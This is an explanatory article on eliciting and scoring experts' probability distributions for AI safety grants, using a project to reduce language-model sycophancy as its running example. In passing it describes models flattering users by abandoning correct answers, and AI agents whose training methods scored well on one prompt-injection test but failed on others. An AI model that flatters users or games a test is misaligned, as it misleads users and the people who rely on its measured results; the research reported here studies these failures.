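# Eliciting calibrated outcome distributions for AI safety research proposals and AI risk forecasts

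## What is a calibrated outcome distribution?

An outcome distribution gives the likelihood of each possible value of an uncertain quantity. A forecast of 12 millimetres of rain is a single best guess, and adding a 5% chance of more than 40 millimetres supplies part of a distribution. A forecaster is calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty. Funders of AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, need such distributions to estimate how much a proposed project will achieve. Forecasters need them to estimate when AI will reach some ability or how much damage it might do. Nobody can yet measure these quantities, so the usual method is expert elicitation, which means asking people who know the field for a few values with stated probabilities.

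The practice grew out of engineering. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. He proposed to calculate and combine the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures (Nuclear News, 2021). Data on many of those failures did not exist, so the 1975 study drew heavily on expert judgement. A later nuclear safety study had to repeat its elicitation after reviewers strongly criticised the first round for relying mainly on in-house experts. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* summarises the second round, in which about 40 outside experts received training and gave about 1,000 distributions in individual sessions. Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology introduced systematic scoring with his Classical Model, which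 Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) trace to publications from 1987, 1988 and 1991. The method tests experts on seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know, and weights the experts by their results. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) counts 45 professionally contracted applications by 2006 and analyses 33 more from the following nine years.

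### One expert's distribution

A twelve-month project might aim to reduce sycophancy in open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by dropping a correct answer when the user objects. The outcome is the percentage reduction in sycophantic answers on a test that the funder and the researchers agree on in advance. If the original model gives 400 sycophantic answers to 1,000 test questions and the retrained model gives 340, the reduction is 15%.

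The funder asks an expert for three quantiles. A quantile is a value that the outcome falls below with a stated probability. The expert gives 0, 15 and 60 as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. This means the expert sees a 5% chance that the reduction falls below 0, a 50% chance that it falls below 15 (the median), and a 5% chance that it exceeds 60. The range from 0 to 60 is the expert's 90% interval.

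A value below 0 means the retrained model is more sycophantic than the original, which is a real possibility. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) began every prompt with an explicit instruction not to be sycophantic, and sycophancy increased in some models.

The three quantiles fix three points on the cumulative distribution, the curve that gives, for every value, the probability that the outcome is no higher than that value. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the most common way of filling in the rest: the analyst sets a lowest and a highest possible value and joins the points with straight lines. Suppose the analyst picks −20 and 100. The curve leaves the floor at −20 and creeps up to a height of 0.05 at 0. It then climbs steeply to 0.50 at 15, continues at a third of that slope to 0.95 at 60, and flattens out until it reaches 1 at 100.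 Between 15 and 60 its height at a value x is

F(x) = 0.50 + 0.45 × (x − 15) / 45.

At x = 30 this gives 0.65, so the expert's answers imply a 35% chance of a reduction above 30%. The average outcome is about 24, well above the median of 15, because the upper half of the distribution extends much further from the median than the lower half.

The ends of the curve depend more on the analyst's choice of range than on the expert's answers. By default, Cooke's software extends the span of the experts' answers by 10% on each side. With this expert alone, the range would run from −6 to 66, and the chance of a reduction above 80% would be zero, compared with 2.5% for the range of −20 to 100. A funder who cares about rare, very large successes therefore has to ask about them directly.

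### Calibration and informativeness

Whether 0, 15 and 60 is a good answer depends on two properties that are easy to confuse, calibration and informativeness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define calibration as the statistical consistency between forecasts and observations, so nobody can judge it from the forecasts alone. Informativeness, which they call sharpness, is how concentrated a distribution is, and it depends only on the forecast. A narrower distribution is therefore more informative to a funder, whether or not it is right. Hanea and Nane plot one expert with quantiles of 5, 15 and 25 and another with 40, 50 and 60. Both 90% intervals are 20 points wide, but they do not overlap.

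An analyst checks calibration by counting how many outcomes fell in each range of the forecasts. Of twenty outcomes, a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect one below the 5% quantile, nine between the 5% quantile and the median, nine between the median and the 95% quantile, and one above the 95% quantile. The table gives invented results for three people who each forecast the same twenty projects.

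| Forecaster | Width of 90% interval | Below 5% quantile | 5% quantile to median | Median to 95% quantile | Above 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archivist | 60 points | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Enthusiast | 10 points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Specialist | 30 points | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

The archivist knows only how past projects went and gives every proposal the same 0, 15 and 60. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between proposals. The enthusiast reads each proposal and gives intervals a sixth as wide, but 13 of the 20 outcomes fall outside them, where a calibrated forecaster would expect two. This is overconfidence, which means giving intervals so narrow that the truth falls outside them more often than stated, and it is the usual fault of real experts. If all 13 misses had fallen below the 5% quantile, the enthusiast would also have been too optimistic, because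 the intervals would have been too high. The specialist's counts match the stated probabilities slightly less closely than the archivist's, but this shouldn't matter to a funder, because the specialist's intervals are half as wide as the archivist's and the calibration is about as good as 20 outcomes can show.

The archivist closely resembles an example from the weather literature, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days. Gneiting and colleagues simulated a similar case. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a "state of the atmosphere" at random and then an outcome scattered around it. One simulated forecaster used the state, while another ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution. Both passed the standard calibration check, but the intervals of the forecaster who used the state were about 30% narrower. Gneiting and colleagues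 recommend looking for the most concentrated forecasts among those that are calibrated.

A single outcome is very little evidence of whether an expert is calibrated. If the sycophancy project ends with a 70% reduction, the result is above the expert's 95% quantile, but this happens to a calibrated expert one time in twenty. A result inside the 90% interval is even weaker evidence, because an expert whose "90%" intervals contain only half of all outcomes would also get such a result half the time.

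Ten outcomes can usually distinguish a calibrated expert from a severely overconfident one, but detecting milder overconfidence takes many more. Colson and Cooke explain their measure of calibration by asking how likely it is that seven or more of ten outcomes fall outside a calibrated expert's 90% intervals. If the outcomes are independent, the probability is about one in 110,000. A funder who distrusts anyone with four or more misses in ten would wrongly flag about 1% of calibrated experts. The same rule would flag 83% of experts whose 90% intervals contain only half the outcomes, but only 12% of those whose intervals contain 80%. With twenty outcomes and a threshold of five misses, the funder would still flag only 37% of this last group, along with 4% of calibrated experts. An AI safety funder whose grants take a year or more to finish will wait a long time for twenty outcomes from any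 one adviser.

### What a success probability or a review score leaves out

Funders more often ask for something simpler, such as a probability of success or a score from 1 to 5. Suppose that success in the sycophancy project means a reduction of more than 10%. The expert's curve puts the chance of that at 65%. A more cautious proposal, for which the same expert gives quantiles of 6, 12 and 18, also has a 65% chance of success. But the original project has a 20% chance of a reduction below 5%, which would be hard to distinguish from noise in a test of 1,000 questions, while the cautious project's chance of such a small reduction is less than 5%. The original project also has a 35% chance of a reduction above 30%, compared with less than 5% for the cautious one. A funder who needs a dependable fix should therefore choose the cautious project, and one looking for a breakthrough should choose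 the original, but the 65% figure doesn't distinguish between them.

A review score loses the same information and can add a bias. A 3 out of 5 might mean a sure but modest gain, or a likely failure with a small chance of a large gain. *Peer review* (Gallo and Schmaling, 2022) found in an experiment with mock reviews that a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did. Such a bias matters because most failed research leaves a field where it was, while a few projects produce major advances (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021, *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*), so much of a portfolio's value can lie in the upper tail.

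Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, tried to capture that tail in a pilot on life science proposals. Reviewers rated impact from 1 to 10, with each extra point representing a doubling of impact, and gave a median and the 25% and 75% quantiles instead of a single score. Averaging scores on this scale can greatly understate a project's average impact. A project equally likely to score 2 or 8 has an average score of 5, which represents 32 units of impact, but its average impact is 130 units.

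Three quantiles also don't show whether a single value has a large probability. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 30% chance that the method fails and the reduction is exactly 0. The 5% quantile is still 0 and the median may still be 15, but the straight-line curve puts only 5% of the probability at or below 0 and spreads the other 25% over small positive values. The Classical Model, as Hanea and Nane present it, assumes a continuous quantity, so it can't represent a 30% chance of exactly 0. A funder who wants to know the chance of no result should ask for it as a separate number.

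### Resolvable outcomes

This checking is possible only if someone can eventually determine the outcome. An outcome is resolvable when the forecaster knows in advance what will be measured, on what date, and who will decide. Wu and Dworkin required a resolution date and written criteria for each forecast, and planned to have a panel of subject experts score the impact of finished projects. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), which ran the pilot, says one of the main strengths of the approach is that programme officers can later compare reviewers' predictions with results. Written forecasts also guard against hindsight bias. The Good Science Project observes that it is harder to say everyone knew a project would work if reviewers had given it a 30% chance.

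Even sycophancy, which looks like an easy case, needs a carefully chosen measure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. One, giving up a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models before post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) and present in every model after it. A project could therefore reduce one behaviour without changing the other. Units matter as well. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting one form of sycophancy by up to 17 percentage points on a public test, which would halve a starting rate of 34% but reduce a starting rate of 85% by a fifth.

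The choice of test can decide whether the expert appears to have been right. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce sycophancy in a small open-weight model. They measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. When the score is the share of answers free of sycophancy, this equals the percentage reduction in sycophantic answers. The best method closed 67.7% of the gap on one test, 33.3% on another, and 26.4% on the combined score. The expert's quantiles were 0, 15 and 60, so the last two results fall within the expert's range and the first falls above it.

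Much safety work has no agreed test. Chen and colleagues chose failures such as deception and sycophancy because public benchmarks for them exist, and contrasted them with problems such as finding out what a model knows but does not report, where flawed human judgement can let errors through. Some dangerous behaviours are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. A project can also do well on a test without solving the problem the test is meant to measure. When the agents worked against a single test of prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third. A funder can reduce this danger by keeping one test secret from the researchers, as Chen and colleagues did in their main experiments, or by having a panel judge the results, although a panel's verdict is harder to predict.

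A failed project can also be useful. One that shows convincingly that a popular training method does not reduce sycophancy would resolve at 0, though it might save other teams a year of work. Wu and Dworkin recognised that null results have value, but left them out of their pilot to limit the burden on reviewers.

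## How should experts be asked for their uncertainty?

Experts tend to give distributions that are far too narrow, even for quantities in their own field. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) analysed 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts from 49 studies, all of quantities with known true values. They checked where each true value fell in the expert's distribution and found that the true values were concentrated at the two ends. If the experts had been calibrated, the true values would have been spread evenly, with as many in the top twentieth of the distributions as in any other twentieth.

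In one of the 49 studies, 20 experts on ice sheets answered 16 test questions each. Their 90% intervals missed the truth in 128 of 320 cases (40%), counted from the positions of the true values that Nane and Cooke print. Calibrated experts would have missed about 32 times. One expert missed on 12 of the 16 questions and another on only one. Most of the panel shared some mistakes. On one question, for example, the truth lay above the 95% quantile of 15 of the 20 experts. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) tested each expert in the same 49 studies. About three-quarters did so poorly that a calibrated expert would do as badly less than 5% of the time.

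Laboratory results are worse. According to Moore and Healy, 90% intervals contain the truth less than half the time, and in the experiment in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* they did so only 30% to 35% of the time. Expertise helps with some questions. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 93 experts and 1,459 laypeople gave 75% intervals for four outcomes. A calibrated person's intervals would contain three of the four outcomes on average, but the experts' contained 1.8 and the laypeople's 0.5. But information technology professionals did no better than students on questions that included their own industry. Their intervals were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

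Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, offer an explanation. They asked people for probability distributions of quantities such as the daily commuting time of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia, for which census data give the real distribution. The answers were about as concentrated as the real distributions, which is too narrow for anyone who is unsure where the real distribution lies. Suppose an expert knows that 90% of projects like the sycophancy project give results within some 40-point range, but doesn't know whether that range starts at −10 or at 10. The expert's own 90% interval then has to be wider than 40 points. Soll and colleagues found that people were aware of gaps in their knowledge but did not widen their distributions enough to reflect them. Telling experts to be humble is therefore unlikely to be enough, and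 much of the research has looked for questions that draw out wider answers.

### Fixed quantiles

The most common format asks for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, and some studies add the 25% and 75% quantiles. An organiser can ask for the outer two as a single range ("give a range that you are 90% sure contains the result") or as two separate numbers ("give a value that the result has a 5% chance of falling below" and "give a value that the result has a 5% chance of exceeding"). People give different intervals in response to the two versions, although the answers should match. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern cites an experiment with 80% intervals in which the single range contained the truth 39% of the time and the separate bounds 57%. *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2023) gives one explanation from earlier research, which is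 that two questions make people search their knowledge twice and come up with more varied evidence.

Mandelkern argues from such gaps that the apparent overconfidence depends on the question format, which casts doubt on the idea that people are simply too sure of themselves. This may be true of people's psychology, but a funder sees only the interval, and an interval that is too narrow is misleading whatever the cause. Even with the better question format, the 80% intervals contained the true answer only 57% of the time.

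Some organisers ask for less extreme quantiles. *Health Opportunity Costs* used 80% intervals because experts are typically less overconfident with these than with wider ones. In one set of experiments, 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals about right and 50% intervals too wide. But an 80% interval leaves a tenth of the probability beyond each end, so a funder learns less from it about rare, very large successes.

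Quantile questions can also lead to simpler errors. Hanea and Nane imagine asking how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. If an expert's median is one, the only smaller whole number for the 5% quantile is zero, which implies a 5% chance that a negative number of reefs will become diseased. Experts without statistical training sometimes give the same value for two quantiles, or give 0% and 100% as the outer quantiles of a percentage. Hanea and Nane advise covering these errors in training and asking about quantities in the form experts normally use. For example, a researcher who thinks in sycophantic answers per thousand should not have to convert them into a percentage reduction while also judging probabilities.

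### The four-step question

With fixed quantiles, the organiser chooses the probability and the expert gives the corresponding values. With the four-step question, the expert chooses both, giving the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and finally their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest.

Suppose an expert on the sycophancy project answers 5, 40, 15 and 60%. Another expert might be 85% confident in a different range, so the analyst has to convert all the answers to a common level before combining them. The organisers of *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia* did this for estimates such as the number of boats arriving from Indonesia and the number of dogs on each, converting every range to an 80% interval. The usual method is to stretch the distance from the best guess to each end in proportion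 to the confidence required. To get from 60% to 90%, the analyst multiplies both distances by 90/60, or 1.5:

lower end = 15 − 1.5 × (15 − 5) = 0

upper end = 15 + 1.5 × (40 − 15) = 52.5.

This conversion is rough because it adds the same width for every extra percentage point of confidence, whereas in most distributions the outer points require more. With a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the right multiplier would be about 1.95, which would put the ends near −5 and 64. Proportional stretching can therefore put back some of the overconfidence that the format is supposed to remove.

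Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four-step question in three studies with 79 experts in all. Epidemiologists and public health experts predicted infectious disease rates, and ecologists and biologists predicted marine invertebrate populations. Across the three studies, 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, much closer to the stated level than in most earlier work. The earlier work involved different people and questions, so a direct comparison is more informative. Two of the studies compared the four-step question with a three-point version that leaves out the final question about confidence. The four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true gain could be large or close to nothing.

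People are badly overconfident about intervals they produce themselves, but show little or no overconfidence when they judge how likely a given interval is to contain the truth. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains this with a model in which people base judgements on a small sample of cases that come to mind. If an expert thinks of four comparable projects and reports the lowest and highest results, the range will on average cover only 60% of the distribution, since the range of n random draws covers an average of (n − 1)/(n + 1). The expert would need 19 cases to reach 90%. But if someone else proposes a range and the expert estimates what share of the remembered cases falls inside it, the estimate will be right on average.

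The four-step question uses only part of this difference, because the experts judge ranges they have just produced, perhaps relying on the same few cases for both tasks.

### Preset bins

With preset bins, the expert doesn't choose any values. The organiser divides the whole range of outcomes into intervals, such as a reduction below 0, from 0 to 10, from 10 to 20 and so on, and the expert splits 100% probability among them. Haran, Moore and Morewedge reported in 2010 that 90% intervals calculated from these answers were wider than intervals people gave directly, and contained the truth more often. In some cases the overconfidence disappeared.

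Hu and Simmons suspected that the format had produced the result. People given eight bins may feel obliged to put something in most of them, even bins they think impossible, which would widen the calculated interval without changing what anyone believed. They therefore ran ten preregistered studies that measured everyone's confidence in the same way. Participants first predicted the result of an American football game or the preferences of other survey respondents. Some then filled in bins, while others gave a 90% interval or skipped this step. Everyone then rated their confidence in their original prediction and estimated the chance that it was right. In one study, they also chose between a sure 20 cents and a bet on their prediction that could pay 40 cents.

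Filling in the bins usually made people more confident and sometimes had no effect. Hu and Simmons had expected it to make people less confident. They concluded that dividing up the probabilities tends to reinforce what people already believe.

These studies measured people's confidence in a best guess, not whether their binned distributions were calibrated. Bins might still help a funder who uses only the distribution, even if they leave the expert more confident. However, if people fill bins just because the bins are there, their answers will depend on how the organiser divides the range. An expert might give more probability to a reduction above 60% when it is split into four bins than when it is a single bin. Soll and colleagues found that participants who used bins were still overconfident and made their distributions too narrow.

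Of the three formats, separate questions for the lower and upper quantiles have the clearest measured gain over a simple alternative, and they require no extra work. The organiser can also add a quick final question about confidence. After asking for the 5% and 95% quantiles, the organiser can ask "How likely is the result to fall between these two numbers?" and point out the inconsistency to any expert who answers 70% instead of 90%.

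### Putting experts in a group

Most organisers consult several experts and have to decide whether to let them talk to each other. Discussion can correct misunderstandings and spread evidence that only one person had, but it can also let a senior or forceful member pull everyone towards the same wrong answer. *Expert opinion in decision-making*, a systematic review, lists dominant voices, groupthink and deference to hierarchy as well-documented risks of panels that meet in person. The three best-known group procedures try to keep the benefits of discussion while limiting these risks.

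In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, a facilitator circulates a summary of the answers, and the experts answer again, often for several rounds. Their answers usually move closer together, but Hanea, Burgman and colleagues point out in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that agreement is not the same as accuracy. Reviews of the method suggest that judgements improve when the feedback includes the experts' reasons as well as their numbers. Because the experts never talk directly, they can go through every round with different interpretations of the question.

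IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of estimates. The experts first research the question and answer it privately. A facilitator then shows them all the answers and leads a discussion, online or in person, about where they differ and why. Afterwards each expert gives a second, anonymous estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, so the funder can see any remaining disagreement. Researchers have since applied both Delphi and IDEA to AI risks.

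The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is designed to produce a single distribution that the group accepts. It too starts with private judgements, which the experts then explain to each other. A facilitator then asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion. The observer's distribution need not be an average of the experts' own. *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, an assessment for the European Food Safety Authority, used the method with seven experts, and the authority recommends no more than six to eight. In *Pain score distribution*, a study of elbow surgery, the experts' individual curves were too far apart for the organisers to average, so the group met online and agreed on one. A single agreed curve gives a decision-maker a usable answer, but it can hide disagreement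 among the experts, which a funder may want to know about.

In a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, Hanea and colleagues found that the dependence between participants' answers was effectively the same before and after discussion. Over four years, 150 participants in groups of about ten used IDEA on 155 questions about world events. The result is encouraging because a common objection to discussion is that it makes experts' errors more alike, so that combining their answers helps less. But the questions had yes-or-no answers and much of the discussion took place in writing, so a heated meeting about a controversial research agenda might go differently.

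Discussion can also make experts less sure of themselves. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* reports that experts on New Zealand bays gave wider intervals after a group workshop than before it. This is probably an improvement, since most experts' intervals start out too narrow, but proving it would require comparing the intervals with true values.

No group procedure can do much about a mistake that almost everyone shares, like the one the 15 ice-sheet experts made. Across 10,189 forecasts from 40 panels, however, *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found that experts clustered moderately in where they put their medians, but much less in whether their 90% intervals contained the true value. A typical panel therefore includes people whose intervals would have contained a result that a colleague's missed, and discussion gives them a chance to explain their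 reasoning.

### From three quantiles to a curve

The straight-line curve described earlier is one way to turn three quantiles into a full distribution. Hanea and Nane call it the minimally informative choice because it adds as little as possible to what the expert said. Another way is to fit a smooth curve, such as a normal or lognormal, to the three quantiles. A smooth curve looks more natural than one with sudden jumps in probability, but it adds information that the expert never gave and may disagree with.

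The expert on the sycophancy project gave quantiles of 0, 15 and 60. A normal curve can't fit these because it is symmetrical, but two halves of different normal curves joined at the median can, and so can a lognormal curve shifted to the left. If the reduction is x, the shifted lognormal assumes that the logarithm of x + 7.5 is normally distributed. Adding 7.5 turns the quantiles into 7.5, 22.5 and 67.5. Each is three times the one before, so they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as the curve requires. The table shows what is implied by four curves that all pass exactly through the expert's three points.

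| Curve through 0, 15 and 60 | Chance of a result below −5 | Chance of a reduction above 30 | Chance of a reduction above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, range −6 to 66 | 0.8% | 35% | 0% |
| Straight lines, range −20 to 100 | 3.8% | 35% | 2.5% |
| Two half-normal curves | 1.4% | 29% | 0.9% |
| Shifted lognormal | 0.05% | 22% | 2.1% |

The curves differ most in their tails. All four put 5% of the probability beyond each outer quantile, but they spread it over different distances. The chance that the project makes the model noticeably more sycophantic is about 75 times as high on the second curve as on the last. The shifted lognormal has a lower bound of −7.5 but no upper bound, so it gives about a 1% chance to a reduction of more than 100%, which is impossible.

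The curves differ less in the middle, but the differences could still change a decision. A funder who counts a reduction above 30% as a breakthrough would see a 35% chance on one curve and a 22% chance on another. The analyst could resolve much of the choice between curves by asking a fourth question, for the 75% quantile, which is 40% on the straight-line curves, about 33% on the half-normal curves and about 28% on the lognormal. The analyst can also read the implied probabilities back to the expert ("this curve gives a 2% chance of a reduction above 80%; is that what you think?") and change the curve if the expert disagrees.

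The analyst's choice of curve also affects any score that compares an expert's whole distribution with the outcome. The Classical Model's measure of calibration uses only the quantiles, so the curve doesn't change it.

### Training and feedback

Organisers usually begin with practice questions, so that experts can see how often their intervals miss before they answer the questions that matter. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran some of the earliest experiments on this training. According to the blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), only about a third of true values fell inside people's 25% to 75% ranges before training, when half should have. Feedback raised that share to a little over two-fifths. It also roughly halved the share of true values outside the 98% intervals, but about one in five still fell outside, compared with one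 in fifty for calibrated people. Alpert and Raiffa resorted to pleading with their subjects to set their extreme estimates further apart.

The benefit seems to come from seeing the answers, because thinking again without them does little. In the *Fermian guesstimation* experiment, participants estimated each quantity twice, and some were prompted before the second estimate to consider why their first might be wrong. Their 90% intervals contained the truth 30% to 34% of the time on the first attempt and 31% to 35% on the second. Practice with bins has not reliably helped either. Haran and colleagues found that people who had filled in bins for some questions gave wider intervals on later ones, but Hu and Simmons could not replicate this.

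Training may also work by making people less confident in general rather than better at judging what they know. When intelligence analysts took a calibration course, their intervals, which had been too narrow, became better calibrated. But they had been underconfident on questions with two possible answers, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Hanea and Nane likewise see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of judgement carries over to another, and cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. An organiser who wants 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the results of safety projects should therefore have experts practise giving those quantiles for finished projects whose results they haven't seen.

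## Which scoring rules make an honest distribution the best answer?

Experts who practise on finished projects need a score as well as the answers, but some obvious scoring rules encourage bad forecasts. If the organiser counts how many 90% intervals contain the truth, an expert can get full marks by always answering "−1,000 to 100". If the organiser instead checks whether exactly 90% of an expert's intervals contain the truth, an expert with twenty questions can pass by giving that answer eighteen times and an impossible range, such as 200 to 201, twice. The funder would learn nothing about any project from these intervals.

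A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect a worse score from any other report. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes a project has a 70% chance of success expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%.

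An improper rule can reward forecasters for claiming far too much certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, examined 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a normal curve centred on the average of five weather simulations, and its standard deviation was a chosen multiple of the spread among the five. The simulations tended to agree too closely, so the best multiple should have been above 1. Under four proper rules it was between 1.6 and 2.4. Under a reasonable-sounding but improper rule, which awards the height of the curve at the outcome, it was 0.05, so a forecaster trying to score well would have claimed to know the pressure almost exactly.

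### From one quantile to an interval

The simplest proper rule for quantities scores one quantile at a time. Suppose an expert reports q as the quantile at level τ (0.95 for the 95% quantile), and the outcome is y. The quantile score, or pinball loss, is

τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above q,

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below q.

Lower scores are again better. For the 95% quantile, the score rises by 0.95 for each point the outcome is above q and by 0.05 for each point it is below.

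It takes only a few lines to show that this rule is proper. Let F(q) be the probability, in the expert's own opinion, that the outcome is below q, and suppose the expert considers raising q by a small amount d. If the outcome is below q, the loss rises by (1 − τ) × d. If the outcome is above q, the loss falls by τ × d. The expected change is therefore

F(q) × (1 − τ) × d − (1 − F(q)) × τ × d = (F(q) − τ) × d.

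This is negative when F(q) is less than τ and positive when F(q) is greater than τ, so the expected loss is lowest where F(q) = τ, which is the quantile the organiser asked for. If the expert on the sycophancy project, whose 95% quantile is 60, said 50 to look more confident, the expected loss would rise by 0.5 on the straight-line curve.

The interval score combines two quantile scores. A 90% interval leaves out a probability of α = 0.10, half of it at each end. Adding the quantile scores for the 5% and 95% quantiles and multiplying the sum by 2/α gives

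interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval.

The distance is zero if the outcome is inside the interval. For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20, so a miss by one point carries the same penalty as 20 points of extra width.

*Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that no scoring rule can make an honest answer the best one for a looser request, such as "any range that you are 90% sure contains the result" or "the shortest such range". This is another reason to ask for the 5% and 95% quantiles as separate numbers.

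### Two reviewers

Suppose Reviewer A gives the sycophancy project a 90% interval of 0 to 60, and Reviewer B, who is more confident, gives 30 to 50. The table shows their interval scores for four possible outcomes.

| Reduction in sycophantic answers | Reviewer A (0 to 60) | Reviewer B (30 to 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 60 | 380 |
| 40% | 60 | 20 |
| 55% | 60 | 120 |
| 70% | 260 | 420 |

If the outcome is 12%, B misses by 18 percentage points and scores 20 + 20 × 18 = 380. If it is 40%, B's narrower interval scores 40 points better than A's. If these were the only two possible outcomes and 12% had probability p, B's expected score would be 20 + 360p, which is better than A's 60 only if p is below about 11%. B's narrow interval is therefore a good answer only for someone who really thinks a miss that large is unlikely. If A has the beliefs of the expert with quantiles of 0, 15 and 60, and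 the analyst draws the straight-line curve from −20 to 100, A expects a score of 90 from the honest interval and 325 from copying B.

The interval score takes no account of the median. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe a weighted interval score that includes it, which they planned to use for the COVID-19 forecasts that many teams were submitting to a shared hub. For three quantiles with median m, it is

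(0.5 × |y − m| + 0.05 × interval score) / 1.5.

A's median is 15% and B's is 40%. If the outcome is 12%, A scores 3 and B scores 22. If the outcome is 40%, A scores 10.3 and B scores 0.7. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) also uses this score for AI forecasters, applying it to seven quantiles from each system.

### Scores for a whole distribution

With more and more evenly spaced quantiles, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which uses the whole cumulative curve F:

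CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 for values of x below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards, so it is the curve of a forecaster who knew the outcome. The CRPS adds up the squared gaps between that curve and the actual forecaster's. At each x, the squared gap is a Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be x or less?", which is why the total is proper. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome. A forecaster who said exactly 15 would score 3 at an outcome of 12 and 25 at an outcome of 40, while A's straight-line curve would score about 6 and 12. Lower scores are better, so A's distribution does slightly worse than the single number when that number is nearly right, but much better when it is far off.

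The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For a continuous quantity, the score uses the forecaster's probability density at the outcome instead. The score is infinite if that probability or density is zero.

This makes the logarithmic score a poor choice for three-quantile forecasts, because the score can depend on the range the analyst chooses for the curve. Suppose the sycophancy project achieves a 70% reduction. A's logarithmic score is 6.7 if the analyst drew the curve from −20 to 100, but infinite if the analyst used the default range of −6 to 66, even though A gave the same answers. Bracher and colleagues see no easily justified way to compute the score for outcomes beyond the outermost quantiles. Organisers of influenza forecasting contests in the United States capped the penalty, but a capped logarithmic score is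 no longer proper.

The logarithmic score suits yes-or-no questions and preset bins, where the forecaster states every probability directly. It is particularly useful for rare disasters. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.98 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, the same gap as between forecasts of 100% and 10%. The forecasting website Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, and Good Judgment Open uses Brier scores.

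The two scores can also rank forecasts differently, because the CRPS depends on how far the probability lies from the outcome and the logarithmic score doesn't. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count such as hospital beds needed. The first has an average of 60 and a wide spread, and the second has an average of 80 and a narrower spread. If the count turns out to be 190, the first has the better logarithmic score because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second has the better weighted interval score because its quantiles are closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so the second would have been more useful.

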